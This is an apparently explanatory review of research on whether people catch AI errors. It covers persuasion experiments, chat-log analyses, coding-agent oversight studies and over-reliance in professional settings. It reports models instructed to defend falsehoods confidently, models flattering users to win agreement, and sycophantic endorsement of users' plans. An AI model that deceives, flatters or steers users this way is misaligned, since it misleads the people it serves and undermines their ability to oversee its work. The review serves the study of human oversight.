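
A good track record helped only GPT-5. In the fifth discussion, 90% of people switched to GPT-5's answer if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. True arguments had a clear advantage over false ones when human advisers made them (65% compared with 33%). GPT-5's true arguments had a smaller advantage, just short of significance (78% compared with 63%), but the experiment was too small to show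 that the advantage differed between GPT-5 and human advisers.

The researchers assigned the human advisers' positions at random, so the advisers argued against their own original answer about half the time. They also had no special knowledge of the subject. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for GPT-5. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant who learned that such an adviser had been right might reasonably have attributed it to luck. The comparison is weak evidence of how a chatbot would fare against a doctor or a physics teacher.

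### Flattery and the enjoyment of thinking

The researchers also had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels on a sample against those of two people. When a model disagreed with a participant, its odds of success were about 1.5 times as high in conversations where it complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning. Because a model might flatter people who are already starting to agree with it, the researchers also analysed its first message alone, adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. In that analysis, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success, with odds about 2.5 times as high.

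The flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused people to switch. It also wasn't essential, since GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still persuaded most of those who disagreed with it.

People who enjoy effortful thought, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, a person who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait was about 4 percentage points less likely to switch. This small effect just missed significance once the researchers corrected for testing ten traits, but the matching result for changes in confidence remained significant. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not detectably make people harder to persuade, even though those who rated themselves higher did better on the original questions.

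Longer conversations were no more persuasive. In the second experiment, the model's persuasion success fell slightly with each extra message, and in the third and fourth there was no clear relationship. If a model benefited mainly from extra chances to argue, it should have persuaded people more often in longer conversations. However, people who are easily convinced may stop talking sooner, which would hide such an effect.

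### Ordinary errors and missing feedback

Commercial chatbots are not wrong every time, and one that makes a mistake while trying to help may express doubt or correct itself when the user objects. Jones's assistants had instructions to defend falsehoods without expressing doubt or correcting themselves, and GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. In this respect the experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive ordinary errors are.

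In another respect they may understate it. A model told to defend day 5 in the sourdough puzzle can work out that the answer is day 9, and its arguments sometimes become incoherent as a result. A mistaken model argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so users may have no such incoherence to notice. Participants were in any case poor at telling the two situations apart. Even after feedback had exposed the unhelpful assistant in the first experiment, they thought it was about as likely to have made errors as to have been told to mislead them.

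Ordinary errors are also much rarer, which makes it harder to judge a chatbot by its track record. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has an 81% chance of getting four questions in a row right, and one that is right 85% of the time has a 52% chance. Four right answers are therefore weak evidence of which one someone is using. Over 50 answers, the better one would make two or three errors on average and the worse one seven or eight, but the user would need to find out whether nearly all of those answers were right.

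For many questions, users never learn whether the answer was right. They find out quickly that an answer was wrong if the code fails to run or the train isn't there. Advice about diet, savings or a career may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then other causes will have affected the outcome. A question about history or a friend's motives may never be settled. Users may also get feedback mainly on easy, practical questions and come to trust the chatbot on others where its accuracy is quite different, much as Biswas's participants carried their ratings from one task to the next.

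### High ratings without influence

The advisers in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) were free to say what they liked, whereas Jones's assistants always had a position to defend. Each participant had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

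On seven-point scales, participants rated the AI 5.8 for rationality and 5.6 for trustworthiness, and the human advisers 4.5 and 4.4. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant. The study can't rule out a modest effect, since the data are consistent with average donations from about £10 lower to £1 higher after AI advice than after none.

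The most likely reason donations were similar is that the AI seldom pushed participants to change their plans. It endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. When advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. Yet when Maier and colleagues had the model make the decision without a participant, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it apparently adapted to what people already wanted. The decision also had no right answer, so the AI could not have known it better than the participants did.

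In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found the reverse pattern with an AI that did have a position. They asked 240 people to rank three similarly attractive shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Their ratings of the AI's correctness and trustworthiness did not detectably change, though they reported feeling more influenced.

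## How often users object in everyday chats

Unlike participants in experiments, everyday chatbot users seldom have to say whether they accept an answer, so researchers infer their reactions from chat logs.

Suppose ten people ask a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays, and it wrongly tells them that it does. One replies that the museum's website gives different hours, another rephrases the question, and the other eight write nothing more. The log looks the same for all eight, but perhaps two have looked at the website, one remembers that the museum is closed on Mondays, one lost interest before reading the answer, and four will go on a Monday and find it closed.

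A chat log can show a correction, a complaint, a rephrased question or an abrupt end, but not what a silent user believed or whether they checked the answer elsewhere. An objection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error, because people also object to correct answers.

### Visible and invisible failures

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats anonymously. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and AI models labelled all of them.

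Under the labelling rules, a failure is visible if the user noticed it and reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot, showing frustration or restating the request. It is invisible if the user "did not catch it or react to it". A conversation is mixed if the user reacted to some problems and not to others. The annotating model, Claude Opus 4.6, found a failure in 62,557 conversations (63%). Of these conversations, 12% had visible failures, 79% had invisible failures and 9% were mixed.

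The 63% is not an error rate, because failures can include accurate replies that missed what the user wanted. "Invisible" failures include both problems the user never noticed and problems the user noticed but didn't mention. The labelling rules describe users in this category as leaving with a false sense of success, but a transcript in which the user doesn't object is not enough to confirm that.

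The same ambiguity affects Potts and Sudhof's types of invisible failure. In a "confidence trap", the AI says something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it without challenge. Sometimes the log contains evidence of acceptance, as when the user's next message builds on the false claim. In a "walkaway", the conversation ends with the user's goal unmet and no complaint. Walkaways were the most common type, and Potts and Sudhof think many happen because a failure makes the user give up. A user who gives up for that reason has noticed the failure, even though it is invisible to someone reading the log.

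The labels are rough. Three AI models tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error or a correction by the user. The final annotator then chose the labels from a summary of these tags, without reading the conversation. Two AI annotators who worked this way agreed on 94% of the failure labels, but they used the same summaries, so they could agree even where the tags were wrong. When they read the conversations themselves, they agreed only moderately about confidence traps (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and barely about walkaways (0.16).

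### Chats with only one message

In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message. Users can't object to an answer in the chat without writing again, so almost any failure in these conversations counts as invisible. These conversations probably account for at least half of the invisible failures. In a sample of them, 41.7% contained a failure, and at that rate they would account for about 26,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures in the whole set.

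In conversations where the user wrote more than once, 50% of failures were invisible. This figure excludes everyone who left after one bad answer, whether or not they noticed it was bad. It also makes people seem readier to object than they are, because a user who corrects the first answer turns a one-message chat into a longer one with a visible failure.

### Newer models without new users

The answers in these logs came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the one-message chats and had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that the pattern will continue with newer models.

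The fall in failures is informative, although Opus 4.6 graded some of its own answers. But the rerun can't show whether people catch a larger or smaller share of errors now than they did in 2023, because no user saw the new answers and could object to them. Nearly every failure therefore had to be counted as invisible, however obvious it would have been to a reader.

### Objecting to errors or to disagreement

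Users' objections would be a good sign of error if users objected mainly when a chatbot was wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) offers a way to test this, using a later release of WildChat that runs to July 2025. The main sample has 1,777 conversations in which the user stated a position, the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it, and the user replied. One AI judge decided whether the user's reply pushed back, which meant doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant had said, or insisting on the original position. An AI judge also rated whether the assistant's position was correct.

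| Share of users who pushed back | Assistant judged correct | Assistant judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant challenged the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Assistant endorsed the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users pushed back about 12 percentage points more often when the chatbot contradicted them, but only about 5 points more often when it was wrong. They objected more often when it correctly challenged them than when it agreed with their mistakes.

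Suppose that one in five of the positions an assistant takes is wrong. An objection from the user is then weak evidence of an error. On Huang's figures, it raises the chance that the assistant was wrong from 20% to about 24% if the assistant had challenged the user, and to about 30% if it had endorsed them. A reply without an objection lowers the chance only to 19% in either case, so a reader of the log would learn almost nothing from it.

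Even this small signal is uncertain because the margins of error overlap in both rows of the table, though it may also be an underestimate. When a second AI model judged whether 150 of the challenges were correct, users had objected to 14% of the correct ones and 27% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, an objection would raise the chance of error from 20% to about 33%. However, the two models agreed only moderately about which challenges were correct, and an "incorrect" challenge was often an unwarranted refusal rather than a false statement.

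The overall rate of pushback is also uncertain. Huang selected unusually clear challenges, and in a random sample of 50, only 8–10% of users pushed back. But the judge that labelled pushback found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public dataset, so it probably missed some here too.

The 23.8% and 12.2% should not be read as catch rates, because about 19% of users also objected to correct challenges. Most objections to incorrect challenges may therefore have had little to do with the error. Park and colleagues' readers similarly reported errors in sound arguments whose verdicts went against the annotators' label.

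Cases where the assistant endorses a user's mistake are even harder to interpret, because to catch the error, users would have to find the flaw in their own reasoning. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because to an outside observer the crossing takes forever, while the hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing, and the user restated the argument. An AI reviewer read 20 conversations in which a model playing the user had disputed an endorsement. The model corrected the real user's claim in ten of them, but none of the real users corrected their own.

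### Evidence from smaller samples

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, fact-checked 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset built with paid participants from 75 countries. Only 12 of the replies they identified made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author.

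Two users who were choosing between replies each picked the one with the most mistakes. This is better evidence that they missed the mistakes than silence would be, because seeing them would have given the users a reason to choose another reply. But an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up, and another user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda. Both would count as objecting in a chat log.

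In *WallM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp for people in Pakistan and Sudan and members of the African diaspora in the United States. They examined a sample of about 360 queries from the first three months, more than a quarter of them about health. One researcher rated the answers and a second checked the ratings. About 9% of the answers were unacceptable, meaning they were inaccurate, or outdated but worded so that the user couldn't tell.

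The researchers counted any sign of dissatisfaction as doubt, including a correction, a rephrased question or a request for a new answer. Users showed no doubt after nearly two thirds of the unacceptable answers. Most of these unchallenged answers came well into a user's history with the chatbot, so people were not just trying out something new and ignoring its answers.

This estimate rests on only about 32 answers (9% of 360), so the true share that users challenged could easily be as low as 20% or as high as 50%. A few very active people sent most of the queries. Eltigani and colleagues don't report how often people showed doubt about acceptable answers. The chatbot regularly offered a "Get Better Answer" button, which some users may have pressed out of curiosity.

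When users don't object to a failed answer, their later conversations can provide a little evidence of whether they noticed the failure. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined WildChat users who asked for things the model couldn't do, such as reading a web page. Of 144 users who made requests that required internet access, 26 did so in more than one conversation, and they accounted for nearly half of all such conversations. Those who asked again probably didn't realise that the first attempt had failed. Requests for images seemed to stop sooner, perhaps because the model's reply made its inability obvious. The evidence is indirect, since the study identified users by internet address, which several people can share, and heavy users have more chances to repeat themselves.

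### How often users question a model's reasoning

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. According to an AI classifier, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations, checked facts in 8.7% and pointed out missing context in 20.3%.

These are shares of all conversations, including those in which Claude made no mistake, so they don't measure how often users question faulty reasoning when it occurs. A low rate could mean that users are careless or that they seldom saw anything to question.

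Users questioned answers in 17.9% of conversations where they refined the work over several turns, compared with 3.2% of those where they did not. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and push back. But part of this gap follows from how Anthropic defined the behaviours, because questioning an answer is one way of staying in the conversation.

People questioned Claude less when it produced something for them to use, such as code or a document. They questioned its reasoning in 13.0% of these conversations, compared with 16.2% of the others, and checked facts in 5.5%, compared with 9.2%. Polished work may seem not to need checking. Users may also check it outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The news site ThePrint misread this result in *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI*. The 3.1 is the percentage-point difference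 between the two rates of questioning Claude's reasoning, and those rates are shares of conversations, not people.

Programmers often correct coding agents, which write and edit code in a project. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted real sessions by how the user behaved, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. This type was the most common even in "vibe coding", where people leave the coding to the agent, and made up 36.7% of those sessions. Potts and Sudhof likewise found visible failures most strongly associated with software development. Programmers can often see that the code doesn't work and have to say so to get it fixed, whereas someone who is given the wrong hours for a museum has no reason to report the error after finding the right ones.

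OpenAI has used people's follow-up messages to measure satisfaction with ChatGPT. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), an automated classifier found good interactions more than four times as common as bad ones by mid-2025. This ratio doesn't measure accuracy, because users who believe a false answer may be satisfied with it. People also struggle to judge satisfaction from a transcript. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that human annotators in the OpenAI study hardly agreed on the quality of an interaction, with a kappa of 0.13.

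### Checks outside the chat

For *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to question 129 people who had signed up for its courses. About half (51%) described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, tests, a colleague or another AI. Someone who finds an error this way may correct it in their own draft and never mention it to Claude.

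Ordinary users probably check less than the interviewees, who had chosen to take a course on working with AI. About two thirds of the interviewees who answered a survey question about how often they used AI also said they used it every day. The 51% is the share of people who described such a check when asked about their recent work, so it doesn't show how many answers they checked. Eighteen accounts described an error the person had missed at first, but the interviews can't show how many errors people never found.

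### The range of possible catch rates

The logs set only very wide limits on the catch rate. If every silent user in Potts and Sudhof's data was deceived, users caught at least one problem in only 21% of failed conversations, those that were visible or mixed. If every silent user noticed the failure, the catch rate was 100%. The range is 50% to 100% for conversations in which the user wrote more than once, and a little over a third to 100% for the WhatsApp chatbot.

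Users probably notice some of a model's failures and miss others. People who got a reply to the wrong question knew what they had meant to ask, so many of them must have seen that the reply was useless. But the WildChat users who kept asking for web pages had evidently not understood that the model couldn't read them.

The overall catch rate depends almost entirely on how many of the users who didn't object still noticed the failure. If a fifth of them did, which is roughly how often Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants rejected a wrong answer, the rate would be about 37%. If half of them did, it would be about 60%.

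For factual errors alone, the catch rate could be lower than 21%. The failures in these logs include misunderstandings and ignored instructions, which users can recognise without knowing the subject. They would need that knowledge to spot a false date or an invented book title, and Potts and Sudhof don't report what share of purely factual errors drew an objection. More logs of the same kind would not narrow the range, because they would not show what silent users thought and did after they stopped typing.

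## Skill, effort and misplaced confidence in one's own checking

Checking an AI's answer helps only if the check could reveal the error. The clerk in the well problem could redo every sum, feel sure that the work was thorough, and still miss the faulty step. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated an AI's work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do to evaluate it, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or asking questions. Effective oversight is finding the error and fixing it. In this example, the clerk would have perceived and behavioural oversight but not effective oversight.

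### Faulty code that passes its checks

Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people aged 19 to 35 who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, such as removing duplicates from a waiting list or adding up members' charges. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it, but could submit it only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

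Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the checks for another, and code with a silent defect for the third, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The order varied between participants. They saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. They recognised another four but failed to fix them, so they caught about 45% in total.

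Both percentages depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Only one of 12 participants fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, while nine of 12 fixed a mistake in how the code handled refunds. Average confidence was high for both tasks (4.08 and 4.50 out of 5).

### A test that exposes a missing refund

In the refund task, the code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored both cancelled charges and refunds. Suppose a participant tries three examples.

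| Example | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The code gives the right total in the first two examples, as it would without the defect. The second example tests one of the requirements, so a participant who tried it could reasonably feel careful. Only the third distinguishes the faulty code from correct code. To think of it, a participant has to notice that the requirements treat refunds and cancellations differently, and that nothing so far has tested refunds. Reading the code closely could also reveal the mistake.

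### Where the checks fell short

In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, participants did more than run the required checks. To work out how far each attempt got, the researchers used activity logs and messages to the agent, and video where these were unclear.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
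| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

About two thirds of the failures (29 of 43) happened before the participant had tested any particular requirement. Some people asked the agent to check its own code, or had it write the tests and then ran them. This can work if the user understands what the tests cover, but otherwise the user is relying on the agent to evaluate the code as well as write it.

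The five people who misread the evidence had a wrong result on their screens, but to recognise it as wrong they needed to know the right one. A participant who runs the refund example without first working out that the total should be zero may see $40 and move on.

Participants checked more effectively in the second round, though not more often. They went beyond the required checks in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but they recognised the defect through a targeted check in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Seeing their first results may have taught them what to look for. It may also have made them suspicious of the experiment. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Everyone had seen their results and had more practice by the second round, so the study can't separate these explanations.

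### Confidence, thoroughness and time

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they had left a silent defect in the code. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 among those who had fixed the defect and 4.12 among those who had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94, respectively.

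Participants had some reason to be confident. If all the other solutions were correct, about 80% of what they submitted was right. But they were almost as confident about the faulty 20%, so their confidence was little help in identifying which solutions to recheck. After they saw the first-round results, their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 when participants fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they did not. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves high did not spend more time or run more tests than people who rated themselves low. A rating may therefore show whether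 a person checked more than they usually do, but not whether they checked more than someone else would.

Even this may overstate how well people can judge their own checking. Participants rated their checking after finishing the task, and finding a defect is a good reason to think you were thorough. Someone deciding whether to check further doesn't yet have that evidence.

The time figures have the same problem. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing and retesting the code takes time, so they probably spent some of the extra five minutes after finding the defect. The tasks that took longest also did not have the highest success rates. The refund task had the highest success rate and took 6.1 minutes on average, while the back-to-back classes task had the lowest and took 8.7.

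People who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would succeed.

### Scrutiny after a visible failure

An obvious error might make people check the AI's next piece of work more carefully. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one regular AI user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11.

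Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly renews scrutiny and that a single success may be enough to end it. They consider this tentative because the 11 cases came from only six people. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), but it remained significant after they adjusted for how hard each defect was to find.

Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. A correct answer might make people less careful than they were at the start, but it is at least as likely that these six people were unusually poor at finding defects. Across all the later tasks, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

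### Working habits that went with missed errors

Programmers can run code to see what it does, but people who use a chatbot to write a summary or plan a trip have no such test. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looked for signs of over-reliance among 77 people, recruited from two universities, as they did this kind of work. Participants ranked objects by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and also did one of the two rankings without AI for comparison.

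The researchers gave the chatbot a plausible but wrong ranking, 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, and told it to defend them. In one error, "cells" replaced "particulates" as what a sneeze flushes out. For the summary and the trip, they measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the final answer. For the ranking, they measured it as how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

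A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers divided the recordings into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar segments with software, and looked for groups that came mainly from people with high or low over-reliance. They describe five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting long passages five or six times a minute, without editing them | Trip | High |
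| Reading the task material before turning to the chatbot | Summary and trip | Low |
| Going back to the chatbot before placing each item | Ranking | High |
| Scrolling quickly and pasting a large block, with no detailed editing | Summary | High |
| Pausing, then questioning the chatbot about its answer | Ranking | High |

People with low over-reliance pasted less and often edited what they pasted. In the ranking task, they tended to read the chatbot's answer once and then place the items themselves. One asked about conditions on the moon and used the replies to work out a ranking, while several people with high over-reliance asked for the finished list.

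The link between copying and over-reliance results partly from how over-reliance is measured. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors, and someone who left out a false sentence because it was dull scores the same as someone who knew it was false. Reading the material first is a more interesting sign because it gives people something to compare the chatbot's answer with, though it may simply identify the more motivated participants.

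The last pattern is the most surprising, because these people had noticed that something might be wrong but took their doubts to the chatbot that had made the error. Only nine people did this. One asked the chatbot about the lack of air on the moon, and another explained their disagreement to it and said "it convinced me". This chatbot had instructions to defend its mistakes, so questioning an ordinary one may work better.

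Pauses were associated with success in the programming study and with over-reliance in the ranking task. A pause alone is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a user is checking. Software that monitors users for careless checking would also need to detect whether the user then tested the answer or asked the chatbot to defend it.

The evidence for all five patterns is correlational, and each pattern appeared in only one or two of the tasks. The researchers also say they have too little data to predict over-reliance from a person's behaviour.

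### Teachers correcting a harsh grade

Professionals might do better in their own field, where they know what a right answer looks like. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work in a subject they taught, with a list that marked each of five answers as correct or incorrect. The work already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers were told that a colleague had given the grade, and half that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

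The attached grade was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Attached grade too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Attached grade too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the attached grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought the harsh one came from AI rather than a colleague. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points (margin of error 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average distance under the colleague label.

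Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports the 22% as a fall in the likelihood of correction. It is not a drop in the catch rate, because the paper's main outcome is the distance from the fair grade. That distance would also grow if just as many teachers corrected the harsh grade but each raised it by less.

For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference. But the margin of error runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair grade to 0.41 points further away, so the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh grades.

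The AI label explains only a small part of the problem. Even when the harsh grade came from a colleague, teachers remained 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, although the list they had showed that four of the five answers were correct. They were even further from the fair grade when the grade they saw was too lenient. Some may have disagreed with the researchers about the fair grade, but many seem to have stayed close to the first number they saw. They also had little at stake, since the student was fictional and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

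It is unclear why harshness matters. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI, and in their statistical analysis they attribute much of the effect to perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even when the grade was harsh. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

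### Nurses and radiologists with AI predictions

The effect of bad advice was much larger in a nursing study, which its researchers describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Every case included vital signs and laboratory results. Some also included an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

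The researchers measured how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53–67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose they rated emergencies an average of 4 points higher than other cases without AI. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 6.4 points, and a decline of 100% would remove it. With a decline of 120%, they would be slightly less worried about the emergencies than about the other patients.

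On their own, these participants easily judged some cases that the algorithm handled badly, but they misjudged the same cases when they saw its predictions. Highlighting the relevant data made little difference when a prediction was also on the screen. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction.

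The figures describe the algorithm's best and worst predictions, not its average effect. If every prediction were one or the other, and the gains and losses were at the middle of the reported ranges, the algorithm would help on average as long as it was right more than about 64% of the time. That calculation treats every loss of accuracy as equally serious, but a hospital would give more weight to errors that meant missing a dying patient.

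Experienced professionals can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that extra information about the patient improved professional radiologists' performance, but AI predictions on average did not, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. If the same misleading shadow on a scan affects both, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

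### Subject knowledge and experience with AI

None of these studies shows whether professionals catch more AI errors than other people. Goulas and colleagues tested only teachers, and the nursing study had too few licensed nurses for a useful comparison with students. The best evidence on expertise comes from the programmers, who did better the higher they rated their own Python skills. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough, but the overall relationship was statistically significant.

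Skill probably helps in more than one way. A better programmer can read the code, think of an example that might break it and know what the result should be. General ability and a liking for effortful thought may also help, since both were associated with resistance to wrong answers in the reasoning and persuasion experiments. Even so, advanced programmers left more than 40% of the silent defects unfixed, and less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident.

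Participants who often gave AI agents multi-step tasks were no more thorough and fixed no more defects than those who seldom did. A study of 36 people could miss a modest benefit, but there are two reasons to expect little. Frequent use teaches people how to instruct an agent, which doesn't help them work out how a refund should change a total. Frequent users will also have seen many successes, and may never have learned about the silent defects they let through.

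Among the teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49 points), those under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees. It had no detectable effect on those who rated their technological skills lower. Monash Business School quotes one of the researchers as saying that the people expected to be the most capable users were the most likely to defer. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the margins of error for some of the groups overlap. The comparisons measure the label's effect within each group, not which group graded most accurately.

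The nursing researchers write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. In the programming study, what participants tested predicted whether they fixed the defect much better than any trait did. They fixed it in 26 of the 35 cases where a targeted check produced evidence of it, and in only two of the other 36. Some difference is inevitable, because nobody can recognise a defect without evidence of it. But in half of the cases participants never produced that evidence, although nearly all of them had checked something.

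## What helps users catch errors

Researchers have tried to help users catch errors by linking answers to sources, having users think about a question before they see the answer, wording answers less confidently, and marking suspect steps. These aids should increase how often users catch errors by more than they increase how often users reject correct answers, because otherwise they only make users more suspicious.

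### Why lower trust is not enough

Suppose a user reads 100 AI answers, 80 of them right, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. In this example, putting a warning beside every answer lowers both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points. Linking each answer to a source instead lowers the rate for wrong answers by 20 points and leaves the rate for right answers unchanged. In all three cases, the user gets half of the questions right when they reject the AI's answer.

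| | No aid | Warning | Source links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| **Correct in the end** | **79** | **73** | **81** |

Both designs raise the catch rate to 50%, but the user gets six fewer correct answers with the warning than with no aid. The two designs would produce the same result in an experiment that shows people only wrong answers.

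A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested such a disclaimer, modelled on those in real chatbots, on the hypothesis that it would work best for new users or in short interactions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. The same paper describes an intervention that lowered people's general trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of false AI statements on their reasoning.

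### Evidence in place of verdicts

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations and links to sources help users catch errors. The 308 participants each answered eight two-choice questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong AI answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources, so the AI was right half the time. Participants received no feedback.

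| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

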